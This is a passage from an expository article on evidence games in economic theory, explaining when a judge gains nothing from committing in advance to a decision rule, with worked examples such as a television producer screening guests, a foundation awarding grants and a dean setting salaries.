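# Whether a judge gains from committing in advance to a decision rule in evidence games

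## What does it mean for a judge to commit, and why might it matter?

An evidence game is a game-theory model of persuasion. An advocate knows something that a judge does not and wants the judge to make a particular decision. The advocate has some checkable facts and can withhold any of them, but cannot make facts up. The judge sees what the advocate chooses to show, then decides. The advocate could be a prosecutor before a jury, for example, or a manufacturer asking a regulator to certify an aircraft.

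The judge can wait to see the evidence and then do whatever seems best. Alternatively, the judge can fix a decision rule beforehand, which says what to do after each possible presentation of evidence, and follow it even when another decision looks better once the evidence has been presented. Economists call this commitment. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, compared the two approaches for a judge who sets a reward and an advocate who wants it as high as possible. They showed that under natural conditions both approaches lead to the same outcome.

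Whether a judge gains from commitment matters in practice as well as in theory. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, point out that it is often unclear whether a real decision-maker can commit, and that this question doesn't need to be settled if the outcome is the same either way. In other settings, acquiring the power to commit takes resources, so a judge who gains nothing from commitment should not acquire it. When commitment makes no difference, an analyst can also find the best rule by solving the game without it.

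### The parts of the game

The advocate's type, t, is everything the advocate privately knows, including which evidence the advocate holds. The state is the fact the judge cares about, such as whether an aircraft design is sound. The type may determine the state or only give a clue to it. The judge starts with a prior probability p(t) for each type. Type t can send any message in a set M(t), which usually includes silence. A message is a whole presentation, so showing two documents together counts as one message. The judge then picks a decision a from a set A. The judge's payoff is v(a, t), averaged over states if the type doesn't determine the state, and the advocate's payoff is u(a).

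The advocate's payoff u(a) does not depend on the type t, so the advocate ranks the judge's decisions the same way whatever the truth is. This assumption is called type-independent preferences. For example, guilty and innocent defendants both want an acquittal. An advocate's evidence affects only what the advocate can show, not what the advocate wants (Jiang 2020, *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*). The judge therefore cannot sort the types by offering choices that appeal to some and not to others, and can sort them only through differences in the sets M(t).

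Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates evidence with a piano. Saying "I can play" is cheap talk, which proves nothing by itself because every type, pianist or not, can say it. Playing a piece is verifiable evidence, because only pianists can do it. A person who cannot play has no way to prove it, since a pianist could also refuse to touch the keys. In general, a message m proves that the sender's type lies in C(m), the set of types that can send m.

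A judge can often infer something from an advocate's choice of message as well as from its content. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine an election with ten voters in which someone tells you, truthfully, that three particular voters support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would take the three as representative and expect A to win. The same statement is weak evidence if the speaker wants you to believe A will win whatever the facts, because such a speaker would have searched for three supporters to name.

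Many of the theorems also assume normality, which means that the advocate can present all available evidence at once. Formally, M(t) always contains one message that proves everything the other messages in M(t) prove, so C(m) for this message is the intersection of the sets C(m′) over all m′ in M(t). The assumption fails for Lipman's pianist if she plays both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, because she can then prove either skill but not both. Glazer and Rubinstein do not assume normality, since their advocate may be able to present only a limited number of facts.

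### Two timings

| Step | The judge commits | The judge decides freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge announces a decision rule f and can no longer change it | The advocate learns t |
| 2 | The advocate learns t | The advocate sends a message m from M(t) |
| 3 | The advocate, knowing f, sends a message m from M(t) | The judge updates the prior by Bayes' rule |
| 4 | The judge does what f prescribes after m | The judge takes the best decision given the updated belief |

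Here f(a | m) is the probability that the judge takes decision a after message m. With commitment, the advocate knows the rule and picks the best available message given that rule. Without it, the advocate has to predict how the judge will read each message, and the judge has to predict which types send it. In an equilibrium, both predictions are right and neither side wants to change its strategy.

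Let s(m | t) be the probability that type t sends m, and μ(t | m) the judge's belief after m. Following the definition in Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, the triple (f, s, μ) is an equilibrium if four conditions hold:

1. If s(m | t) > 0, then no message in M(t) gives the advocate a higher expected payoff Σₐ f(a | m) u(a) than m does.
2. If f(a | m) > 0, then no decision in A gives the judge a higher expected payoff Σₜ μ(t | m) v(a, t) than a does.
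3. For every message that some type sends, μ(t | m) = p(t) s(m | t) / Σₜ′ p(t′) s(m | t′), which is Bayes' rule.
4. After every message m, the belief μ puts probability only on types in C(m).

A decision rule f is credible if some s and μ make (f, s, μ) an equilibrium. A judge would follow such a rule without having promised to. Glazer and Rubinstein define credibility the same way, but with sequential equilibrium, which puts tighter requirements on beliefs.

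Bayes' rule does not determine what the judge believes after an off-path message, one that no type sends in the equilibrium. Only condition 4 limits the judge's beliefs in that case. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) observe in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that this freedom is why evidence games tend to have many equilibria.

In an example from Jiang, a manufacturer asks the US Federal Aviation Administration to approve an aircraft design, which is good or bad with equal probability. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has proof of the fault with probability 2/3. Otherwise the manufacturer has no evidence. The regulator gets 1 from approving a good design, −2 from approving a bad one and 0 from rejecting, so approval makes sense only if the design is good with probability at least 2/3.

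Suppose manufacturers with proof of a fault hide it with probability h. The regulator's belief that a silent applicant's design is good is then 3/(4 + 2h). If nobody hid proof, this belief would be 3/4 and the regulator would approve silent applicants. But then every manufacturer with proof of a fault would hide it, and the belief would drop to 1/2. In every equilibrium, therefore, the regulator rejects silent applicants, h is at least 1/4, and the regulator's payoff is 0.

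Committing would not help this regulator. If the rule approves silent applicants, everyone with a fault hides it and is approved, which yields ½ − 2 × ½ = −½. To get the faults disclosed, the rule would have to approve designs with a proven fault at least as often as silent ones, and that loses at least as much. The best committed rule rejects everyone and yields 0, the same as without commitment.

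The commitment discussed here is a promise by the judge. In Bayesian persuasion, a better-known model by Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender commits by designing an experiment before knowing the truth and promising to reveal the result. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) ask when the sender can do as well without that promise, which is a different question from whether the judge gains by committing.

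### What silence gives away

A judge who receives no evidence should consider which types would have withheld it. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, showed how far this scepticism can go. In Lipman's simplified version, the type is the quality of a product, the buyer pays what the product seems to be worth, and every seller can prove the product's quality. The seller of the best product will prove its quality, because proof brings a higher price than being grouped with other sellers. The seller of the second-best product then has the same reason to prove its quality, and so on, until silence can only mean that the product is the worst one. This is the unravelling argument. It relies on the buyer's sceptical belief that any message came from the worst type that could have sent it.

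Unravelling leaves commitment with nothing to do. Lipman notes that if advocates can prove any true fact, then for any payoffs u(a) and v(a, t) there is an equilibrium in which the judge decides as if fully informed. No rule can beat full information. (There may be other equilibria. Titova and Zhang point out that when a buyer can only buy or not buy, a seller of high quality may be content to pool with lower-quality sellers as long as the buyer buys.)

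The argument breaks down when the advocate may have no evidence, because silence then has an innocent explanation. In a model that Dye introduced in 1985, the advocate has full proof with probability q and otherwise none. The judge wants to estimate a value and the advocate wants a high estimate. After silence the estimate settles at the number c that solves

c = E[value | the advocate has no evidence, or the value is at most c].

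Advocates with proof of a value above c show it. Those with proof of a lower value stay silent, so the judge can't tell them from advocates who have no proof. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q is one half, c is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Silence still lowers the judge's estimate below the average value of 0.5, but not nearly to 0, the worst possible value. The judge now overrates some advocates and underrates others. Games like this one are where a promise or threat made in advance might conceivably get more information out of advocates.

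### Why committing cannot hurt

Let V(f, s) be the judge's expected payoff when the judge follows f and the advocate follows s:

V(f, s) = Σₜ p(t) Σₘ s(m | t) Σₐ f(a | m) v(a, t).

Let BR(f) be the set of the advocate's best replies to f, the strategies that satisfy condition 1. The committed judge can obtain

V_C = the maximum of V(f, s) over all rules f and all s in BR(f).

Let V_E be the judge's payoff in the best equilibrium without commitment, and let f₀ and s₀ be the strategies in that equilibrium. The value of commitment, V_C − V_E, is never negative. By condition 1, s₀ is in BR(f₀), so (f₀, s₀) is one of the pairs over which V_C is the maximum. Therefore V_C ≥ V(f₀, s₀) = V_E.

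A judge who can commit may choose the equilibrium strategy, and the advocate then has no reason to behave differently. Ben-Porath and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) treats it as the general insight of economic theory on the subject. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a related result for a broad class of two-player games.

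The proof uses two conventions. V_C is defined so that an advocate who is indifferent between several best replies chooses the one that suits the judge. V_E refers to the best equilibrium, which may not be the one that people end up in. Jiang describes a courtroom equilibrium in which the prosecutor never presents anything and the jury always acquits. A jury in that equilibrium might gain a good deal by announcing a rule in advance, even if the value of commitment, as defined here, is zero.

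The remaining question is when V_C is strictly larger than V_E. Lipman gives an example in the second part of the same lectures. The types run from 1 to 1000. Type 1000 has probability 2/1001 and no evidence, while each other type has probability 1/1001 and can prove what it is. The judge names a number and gets 1 if it equals the type and 0 if not. The advocate wants the number to be high. Without commitment, the judge's best guess after silence is always 1000, the most likely of the types that may be silent, so no type shows evidence and the judge is right with probability 2/1001. If the judge commits to answering silence with 0, every type that has evidence shows it, and the judge is right with probability 999/1001.

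### Why the results on evidence came as a surprise

In most games with a leader and a follower, commitment pays. The textbook case is two firms that compete on quantity, where the firm that can fix its output first does better than it would if both chose at once. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a smaller example, in which the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

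| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. If neither side can commit, the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Committing to a coin flip between Up and Down makes the follower indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower then plays Right. Announcing Down without committing to it would not change the outcome, because the follower knows that the leader would gain 1 by switching to Up once the follower had chosen.

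So the leader profits from a plan that they would later like to abandon. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules to set for people with private information. Lipman says the designer of these rules also typically commits to a response that is inefficient after the fact, because it gives people a better reason to tell the truth beforehand. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) has a more general result for two-player games. If a non-degenerate game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise over all their actions, a player can do strictly better than in that equilibrium by committing, unless their equilibrium strategy already gives them the best guaranteed payoff.

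Hancart's condition for commitment to be worthless helps explain the pattern. When the follower has finitely many strategies, commitment has no value if the leader's payoff, as a function of the plan, is continuous at the best plan. In Conitzer's game, the payoff is discontinuous at the best plan, which is to play Up with probability one half. If the probability is just above one half, the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff falls from 2.5 to about 0.5. Without a commitment, the leader would play Up more often than the best plan allows.

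Glazer and Rubinstein found that a judge who can only accept or reject does not need to commit in advance, even when facing a self-interested advocate, which is surprising given this background. Every optimal rule in their finite model is credible, meaning that the judge still wants to follow it after the advocate has moved. They called this "quite rare" for a principal and knew of no general principle that would explain why it happens here.

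## Why does a judge who can only accept or reject gain nothing from committing?

Glazer and Rubinstein study one advocate and a judge with two decisions, accept and reject. The advocate always wants to be accepted. A fully informed judge would accept some types, the welcome ones, and reject the others, the unwelcome ones. There are finitely many types, and type t sends exactly one message from M(t). A decision rule then reduces to one number for each message, the probability f(m) that the judge accepts after m. An advocate who knows the rule picks the message with the highest f(m), so type t gets accepted with probability

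α(f, t) = the maximum of f(m) over all m in M(t).

The judge makes an error by rejecting a welcome type or accepting an unwelcome one, and wants to minimise the total probability of error:

error(f) = Σ p(t)(1 − α(f, t)) over welcome types + Σ p(t) α(f, t) over unwelcome types.

The analysis also stays the same if a wrong decision is worse for some types than for others. The model therefore covers the aviation regulator, for whom approving a bad design is twice as bad as rejecting a good one.

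Since the model does not assume normality, M(t) may contain each of two documents but not both together. Ben-Porath and colleagues credit the first results of this kind to Glazer and Rubinstein, who, they note, assumed less about evidence than most later work did.

### The television guest

A television producer wants a guest with strong political views and doesn't mind which views. The candidate is one of four types:

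| Type | Probability | Possible statements | Welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.2 | hawkish, silence | yes |
| Dove | 0.2 | dovish, silence | yes |
| Pretender | 0.3 | hawkish, dovish, silence | no |
| Ignorant | 0.3 | silence | no |

A naive producer uses each statement only to rule out the types that could not have made it. A dovish statement rules out the hawk and the ignorant candidate. That leaves the dove, with prior probability 0.2, and the pretender, with 0.3, so the chance of a real dove is 0.4 and the producer rejects the candidate. The same goes for a hawkish statement. Silence rules out nobody, and the chance of a welcome guest is again 0.4. This producer therefore rejects everyone and errs whenever the candidate is a hawk or a dove, which happens with probability 0.4.

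Under the naive reading, the pretender's full 0.3 counts against both statements, although the pretender can make only one. A producer who commits to inviting anyone who states a view, hawkish or dovish, does better. This rule admits hawks, doves and pretenders but not ignorant candidates, for an error of 0.3. No other rule does better. Inviting only those who state a hawkish view admits the pretenders and excludes the doves, for an error of 0.5. Inviting silent candidates as well admits everyone, for an error of 0.6.

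Would the producer still follow the rule after hearing the statement? That depends on the pretender. Suppose the pretender sounds hawkish with probability q and dovish otherwise. The producer's belief that the guest is genuine is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3q) after a hawkish statement, and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3(1 − q)) after a dovish one.

If pretenders always sound dovish, the second belief is 0.4, and the producer would rather break the promise and reject anyone who sounds dovish. If they split evenly, both beliefs are 4/7, and the producer is willing to keep the promise. Glazer and Rubinstein call the even split a knife-edge condition, but with their numbers, both beliefs are at least one half for any q from 1/3 to 2/3.

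The pretender gets invited either way, so he is willing to split in any proportion, including one that makes the rule credible. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which every candidate stays silent and the producer invites nobody. Glazer and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 shows that in every finite problem, however many types and statements it has, some pattern of indifferent choices makes the judge want to follow the best rule.

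### Why a random verdict never helps

The judge could also accept some messages with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the television example, suppose the producer tosses a coin to decide whether to invite each candidate who states a view. The error is then 0.35, halfway between the 0.4 from inviting nobody and the 0.3 from inviting all of them. The coin toss averages the errors of these two simpler rules, so its error can't be lower than that of the better rule.

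Proposition 1 extends this to every finite problem by showing that some optimal rule is deterministic, meaning that it accepts each message with probability 0 or 1. The proof starts from an optimal rule that uses as few intermediate probabilities as possible. Suppose it uses at least one, and let α₁ be the lowest. Let Y be the set of types whose highest available acceptance probability is α₁.

- If the welcome types in Y are at least as probable as the unwelcome ones, raise α₁ to the next higher probability in the rule, or to 1 if there is no other. Every type in Y gains the same amount. The other types are unaffected, because they already had something at least as good or cannot send these messages.
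- If the unwelcome types in Y are more probable, lower α₁ to 0. Types in Y have no better message to switch to, and since α₁ was the lowest positive probability, they all drop to 0 together.

Neither change increases the error, and each removes one intermediate probability. But the rule was already chosen to have as few intermediate probabilities as possible, so it cannot have had any.

The argument depends on the judge being able to randomise only the verdict. It does not cover a judge who checks claims at random. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, finds that randomising helps only when the judge can ask questions that the advocate cannot predict.

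### How an arbitrary rule can enforce itself

The best rule can look strange because normality may fail. Suppose five people, Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, each independently support the advocate's position with probability one half. The judge wants to accept if at least three of them support it, but the advocate can prove the support of at most two. An advocate with three supporters has evidence of each one's support but cannot show all of it in a single message.

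If the judge accepts any advocate who shows two supporters, the error is 10/32, because all ten types with exactly two supporters get accepted. The judge does better to accept only advocates who show two supporters of the same sex. Any three supporters include two women or two men, so every welcome type can still get accepted. Only four unwelcome types have a same-sex pair (three have two women and one has two men), so the error falls to 4/32.

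To show that no rule does better, Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle. Take a welcome type x and a set T of unwelcome types such that, for each message x can send, some member of T can send it too. Some member of T can then copy the message that serves x best and be accepted at least as often as x. So the error probabilities of x and of the types in T must add up to at least 1. Here, an advocate with exactly three supporters can show any of three pairs, and an advocate with only the two supporters in a pair can show that pair too. This gives ten inequalities, one for each set of three supporters. Each type with exactly two supporters appears in three of them. By Proposition 1, it is enough to consider deterministic rules, under which each type's error is 0 or 1. Three errors could satisfy at most nine of the ten inequalities, so there must be at least four.

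The same-sex rule is credible too. Suppose the advocate shows the support of Alice and Dan. An advocate with three supporters would have shown two women or two men, so a mixed pair can only come from someone with exactly two supporters, and the judge is right to reject. If the advocate instead shows the support of Alice and Beth, the judge is right to accept, because at least two welcome types (those whose only other supporter is Dan or Edward) would show that pair and only one unwelcome type would, and all of these types are equally likely. The division by sex carries no information about the merits of the case, but the rule works because advocates respond to it in a way that makes the judge's inference correct.

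Accepting any two supporters is also an equilibrium. If advocates choose at random among their supporters, each pair comes from a welcome type with probability 16/26, so the judge has no reason to reject it. The judge errs with probability 10/32 in this equilibrium, compared with 4/32 in another equilibrium of the same game. Like the jury in Jiang's courtroom, a judge in the worse equilibrium could gain from announcing a rule, even though the value of commitment is zero.

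The best rule can be hard to find. Glazer and Rubinstein reduce the problem to choosing an error of 0 or 1 for each type, subject to all the inequalities from the L-principle. Sher's *Persuasion and Limited Communication* (2008) proves that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) proves that even approximating the best rule within any factor below 2 is hard. Sher also shows that under normality, a simple procedure finds both the optimal rule and the equilibrium that supports it, and some optimal rule always treats equivalent evidence alike. Without normality, every optimal rule may need arbitrary distinctions, such as the one between mixed and same-sex pairs.

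### The bridges

To prove that optimal rules are credible, Glazer and Rubinstein turn the problem into one about traffic. Each message is a bridge over a river. Each type is a crowd of size p(t) that wants to cross and can use only the bridges in M(t). The judge decides the probability f(m) that each bridge is open but can't tell the crowds apart. People choose the bridge most likely to be open among those they can use. The judge wants the largest possible net flow, which is the number of welcome people who cross minus the number of unwelcome people who cross. This is the same problem as before, because

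error(f) = (total probability of welcome types) − (net flow).

An assignment says which bridges each crowd heads for, and may split a crowd among bridges that are equally good for it. Let n(m) be the number of welcome people heading for bridge m minus the number of unwelcome people heading there, whether or not the bridge turns out to be open. The rule is credible in the bridge problem if some assignment satisfies two conditions:

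- n(m) ≥ 0 for every bridge that is open with positive probability;
- n(m) ≤ 0 for every bridge that is closed with positive probability.

After hearing m, the judge finds it optimal to accept if the senders of m are at least as likely to be welcome as unwelcome, and to reject if they are at least as likely to be unwelcome as welcome. A judge who accepts with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must be indifferent, which requires n(m) = 0.

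Now take an optimal rule and, among all possible assignments, choose the one that comes closest to satisfying the conditions. Glazer and Rubinstein measure the shortfall by

δ = Σ |n(m)| f(m) over bridges with n(m) < 0, plus Σ n(m)(1 − f(m)) over bridges with n(m) > 0.

If δ is zero, the rule is credible. Suppose instead that δ is not zero and that some bridge, open with probability α > 0, is overloaded, meaning that more unwelcome than welcome people are heading for it. The proof considers all the bridges open with exactly probability α, because people can move between them without losing anything.

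1. Start a cluster with the overloaded bridges among them.
2. If an unwelcome person heading for a bridge in the cluster could use an equally open bridge outside it where n is exactly zero, add that bridge. Repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Check whether any unwelcome person heading for the cluster can still use an equally open bridge outside it.

If someone can, the bridge outside must have n > 0, since the cluster already contains the overloaded bridges and every reachable bridge with n = 0. A chain of bridges then leads from an overloaded one to this one. Suppose we move a small number ε of unwelcome people one step along each link of the chain. The overloaded bridge loses ε people, each bridge in the middle loses ε and gains ε, and the bridge at the end has enough welcome people to offset the ε it gains. Everyone is still heading for one of their best bridges. But δ has fallen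 by αε + (1 − α)ε = ε, which is impossible because the original assignment already had the smallest δ.

If none of the unwelcome people in the cluster have an equally good bridge outside it, the judge should open all the cluster's bridges slightly less often. Fewer unwelcome people then get across, while some welcome people may be able to switch to another bridge and lose nothing. Since the cluster has more unwelcome than welcome people, the net flow rises. That is impossible too, because the rule was already optimal.

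The remaining case is a bridge that is sometimes closed even though more of the people heading for it are welcome than unwelcome. The same argument works in reverse. Either unwelcome people can move towards it from equally open bridges, or the judge would gain by opening it slightly more. So δ must be zero.

In the television example, suppose all the pretenders head for the dovish bridge. Then n is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 there and 0.2 at the hawkish bridge. Moving a mass of 0.1 to 0.2 of them to the hawkish bridge leaves neither bridge with a deficit. These are the splits from 1/3 to 2/3 found earlier. If pretenders had probability 0.5 and ignorant candidates only 0.1, no split would work, because the two bridges together would have 0.4 welcome people and 0.5 unwelcome ones. But in that case inviting everyone who states a view would not be optimal either, since its error would be 0.5, against 0.4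 for inviting nobody.

The proof has a small gap concerning messages that nobody sends. An unused bridge has n = 0, so the two conditions allow it to be open or closed. But a judge who received such a message would have to hold some belief about who sent it, and the evidence may restrict that belief. Suppose qualified applicants can show a licence or a diploma and unqualified ones can show neither. A rule that accepts the licence and rejects the diploma is optimal, because every qualified applicant shows the licence and the judge makes no errors. However, a judge who was shown a diploma would know that the applicant was qualified and would accept.

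The gap is easy to close without changing any type's chance of acceptance. The judge rejects an unused message if some unwelcome type could have sent it, and accepts it if only welcome types could. Rejection gives nobody a reason to switch to that message. Acceptance doesn't either, because if a welcome type could gain from it, the original rule would not have been optimal. So some equilibrium always gives the judge the same payoff as the best rule, even where an optimal rule's response to an unused message has to be changed.

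### The better of two performances

Proposition 3 covers finite problems, but credibility can also hold when there are infinitely many types. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a candidate has completed two tasks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the population that did worse than the candidate on each task, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The judge wants to accept if the average of x₁ and x₂ is at least one half, that is, if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The candidate can prove only one of the two results.

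A judge who took the result shown as typical would accept anything above 1/2. The error would be 1/4, all of it from candidates with one good result and one bad enough to pull the average below one half. A higher threshold c keeps out some of these candidates but also rejects some whose two results are both decent. For c between 1/2 and 1, the error is

(1 − c)² + (2c − 1)²/2,

where the first term counts wrongful acceptances and the second wrongful rejections. The minimum is at c = 2/3, where the error is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

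This calculation compares only thresholds, but the L-principle shows that no other kind of rule does better. Suppose a welcome candidate has both results below 2/3. Reducing x₁ by 1/3 gives an unwelcome candidate with the same x₂, and reducing x₂ by 1/3 gives one with the same x₁. The principle is named for the L that these three points form on a graph. Between them, the two unwelcome candidates can copy anything the welcome one can show, so the three error probabilities add up to at least 1. These welcome candidates fill a triangle with area 1/18, so they and the candidates who can copy them account for an error of at least 1/18. The same argument for two other groups of triangles, which do not overlap with these, raises the minimum error to 3/18, or 1/6.

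To see that the rule is credible, suppose candidates always show the better result. If the judge sees a result t, the other one is evenly spread between 0 and t, and the probability that the two add up to at least 1 is

(t − (1 − t))/t = 2 − 1/t, for t of at least 1/2.

This probability is above one half exactly when t is above 2/3. With a result of 0.6, for example, the probability that the candidate is welcome is only 1/3. It would be 0.6 if the judge had picked the task at random. A judge who accounts for the candidate's choice of task would therefore start accepting at 2/3 even without committing to that threshold.

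### The principle behind the result

Glazer and Rubinstein proved the theorem without knowing of a general reason for it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman later gave one for any finite game between a leader and a follower in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (2023). They call a game aligned if, under some optimal rule, all of the follower's best replies give the leader the same payoff. The leader gains nothing from committing in an aligned game.

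Glazer and Rubinstein's game is aligned because it has only two outcomes. The advocate cares only about being accepted, so any two best replies to a rule give each type the same probability of acceptance. The judge's error depends only on these probabilities. A committed producer is therefore unaffected by whether a pretender sounds hawkish or dovish, and the pretender can choose whatever makes an uncommitted producer want to follow the same rule. Conitzer's row-and-column game is not aligned, because the follower's two best replies to the coin flip give the leader different payoffs, 2.5 and 0.5.

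The proof resembles the argument about the cluster of bridges. Let f* be the optimal rule in an aligned game, and restrict the advocate to strategies that are best replies to f*. This restricted game has an equilibrium (f̂, ŝ). Because the game is aligned, ŝ gives the committed judge the optimal payoff against f*. If f* is also a best reply to ŝ, then f* and ŝ form an equilibrium and the proof is done. If not, f̂ does strictly better than f* against ŝ, and the judge could commit to a rule that follows f̂ with a very small probability and f* otherwise. If that probability is small enough, ŝ is still a best reply, because strategies that were strictly worse against f* remain worse, and none of the best replies to f* does better than ŝ against f̂. The judge would then get more than the optimal payoff, which is a contradiction.

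Hancart proves that commitment is worthless under the continuity condition and shows that alignment implies this condition, so the two explanations are consistent. Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021), in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, find a similar result outside evidence games, for a principal whose payoff depends only on the agent's payoff and type.

To get an advocate to reveal something unfavourable, a committed judge has to offer a reward. If the judge can only accept or reject, the only possible reward is acceptance, since the advocate cares about nothing else. But the judge wants the unfavourable information in order to reject. The same difficulty arises in the allocation problems that Ben-Porath and colleagues study in *Mechanisms with Evidence*. A third decision can make commitment valuable, as an example from Glazer and Rubinstein shows, but having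 only two decisions is not essential to the result. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traces both of Glazer and Rubinstein's results, that randomising doesn't help and that commitment doesn't either, to the more general assumption that the judge's payoff is a concave function of the advocate's.

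## What changes when the judge can give graded verdicts?

The example in which Glazer and Rubinstein show that a third decision can make commitment valuable is abstract, with two types. It could describe a foundation that can give an applicant a full grant, a half grant or nothing. With probability 0.6 the applicant has other funding and a letter that proves it, and the foundation would like to give half. With probability 0.4 the applicant has no other funding and no way to prove this, and the foundation would like to give the full grant. All applicants want as much money as they can get. The foundation's payoffs are:

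| Applicant | Probability | Full grant | Half grant | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other funding, no letter | 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Other funding, has a letter | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the foundation commits to giving half a grant to applicants who show the letter and nothing to the rest. Applicants with a letter will show it, because half a grant is better than none. The foundation gets 1 from each of them and 0 from each of the others, or 0.6 on average. Without lotteries, no other rule does as well. If silent applicants got a full grant, everyone would get one, because applicants with a letter could stay silent too, and the foundation's payoff would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If silent applicants got half a grant, the foundation could get at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

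The foundation would like to break its promise to refuse silent applicants. Once everyone with a letter has shown it, a silent applicant must have no other funding, so the foundation gets 1 from making a full grant and 0 from refusing.

Suppose the foundation cannot commit, and let h be the probability that an applicant with a letter hides it. If h is below 2/3, a silent applicant probably has no other funding, so the foundation gives silent applicants the full grant. But then everyone with a letter would hide it, and h would be 1. So h must be at least 2/3. If h is above 2/3, the foundation gives everyone half and gets 0.2. If h is exactly 2/3, the foundation expects 0 from silent applicants whatever it gives them, and gets 1 when an applicant shows a letter, which happens with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Every equilibrium is therefore worth 0.2 to the foundation, compared with 0.6 under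 the committed rule.

A lottery widens the gap. Suppose applicants value a half grant exactly midway between a full grant and nothing, and the foundation commits to tossing a coin to decide whether each silent applicant gets a full grant or nothing. Applicants with a letter are then indifferent between showing it and staying silent. If they show it, the foundation gets 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. So with three possible decisions, randomisation can be valuable as well as commitment.

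### Why concavity removes both advantages

Both advantages disappear under the concavity assumption that Sher identified. It requires that for each type t, there is a concave function cₜ such that

v(a, t) = cₜ(u(a)) for every decision a.

The condition means that if the advocate is indifferent between an intermediate verdict and a gamble on two more extreme ones, the judge must like the intermediate verdict at least as much as the gamble, whatever the advocate's type. A judge with only two possible verdicts has no intermediate one, so the condition holds automatically.

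The foundation's payoffs violate the condition. When an applicant has no other funding, a half grant gives the foundation −1, while a coin toss between a full grant and nothing gives it ½. The violation occurs however much applicants value a half grant. If they value it as much as a chance w of a full grant, the corresponding gamble gives the foundation w, which is still more than −1. For applicants with other funding, the payoffs satisfy the condition.

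Under concavity, the judge can replace a lottery over verdicts with a sure verdict that the advocate likes equally. Every advocate's incentives stay the same, and the judge does at least as well with each type. If verdicts come in steps, there may be no sure verdict that the advocate likes exactly as much as the lottery. The judge can then use a lottery between the two nearest steps and remove it with the argument used for accept and reject. That argument still applies because the judge's payoff changes at a constant rate as probability shifts between the two steps.

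The judge then gains nothing from commitment either, because the game is aligned, meaning that all of the advocate's best replies to some optimal rule give the judge the same payoff. Under an optimal rule without lotteries, two messages that are equally good for an advocate of type t lead to verdicts with the same u(a), and so give the judge the same payoff, cₜ(u(a)). The foundation's problem lacks this property. Under the coin-toss rule, an applicant with a letter is indifferent between showing it and hiding it, but the foundation gets 1 in one case and −½ on average in the other.

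Less formally, the difference depends on how much the judge loses by punishing silence. The foundation loses less by refusing an applicant who deserves a full grant than by giving that applicant half, so it can threaten to refuse silent applicants at little loss to itself. Suppose instead that such a refusal yielded −3 rather than 0. With a half grant valued midway between refusal and a full grant, both rows of payoffs would be concave, and the best committed rule would give everyone half. The foundation would get 0.2, the same as without commitment. The same reasoning explains Lipman's example, in which the judge has to name the type exactly. If the truth is 1000, answering silence with 0 is no worse for that judge than answering 999.

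### The professor and the dean

Hart and colleagues let the reward be any number x. The judge wants it to fit the type, while the advocate always wants more. Their opening example is a simple version of Dye's model. A dean sets a professor's salary and wants it to be as close as possible to the professor's value, with a loss equal to the square of the difference. The professor may have evidence, such as the acceptance or rejection of a recent paper:

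| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.25 | 90 |
| None | 0.5 | 60 |
| Bad news | 0.25 | 30 |

Without commitment, professors with good news show it and earn 90. Those with bad news hide it, and the dean pays everyone who shows nothing their average value,

(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The dean's expected loss is 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150. All of it arises because the dean cannot tell professors with bad news from those with no news.

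The dean cannot gain by committing to pay professors with bad news differently from those without evidence. Professors with bad news will show it only if it earns them at least as much as silence. The dean could offer 55 for bad news and keep 50 for silence, but these professors are worth only 30, so the loss on them rises from 100 to about 156. Alternatively, the dean could keep 50 for bad news and cut the salary for silence to 45. Professors without evidence are worth 60, so this underpays them even more, and the loss on them rises from 50 to 112.5. The dean does best by paying 50 for both bad news and silence.

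The same reasoning applies to any pool, meaning a group of types that all make the same presentation and get the same reward. A type that is better than its pool would separate without any promise from the judge if it had the evidence. A type that is worse than its pool may well have evidence of this, but it would only confess if the judge rewarded it at least as much as the pool. The judge would then gain nothing by identifying it, just as when the judge can only accept or reject. Cutting the pool's reward doesn't solve the problem, because it hurts the better types, who already get less than they deserve.

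### The equivalence theorem

Let hₜ(x) be the judge's payoff from giving type t the reward x. The theorem assumes that for every belief q, the expected payoff

h_q(x) = Σₜ q(t) hₜ(x)

has a single peak. It rises up to some reward v(q), the ideal reward given that belief, and falls afterwards. For a known type t, the ideal reward is v(t), the type's value. If the loss is the squared error, v(q) is simply the average value under q.

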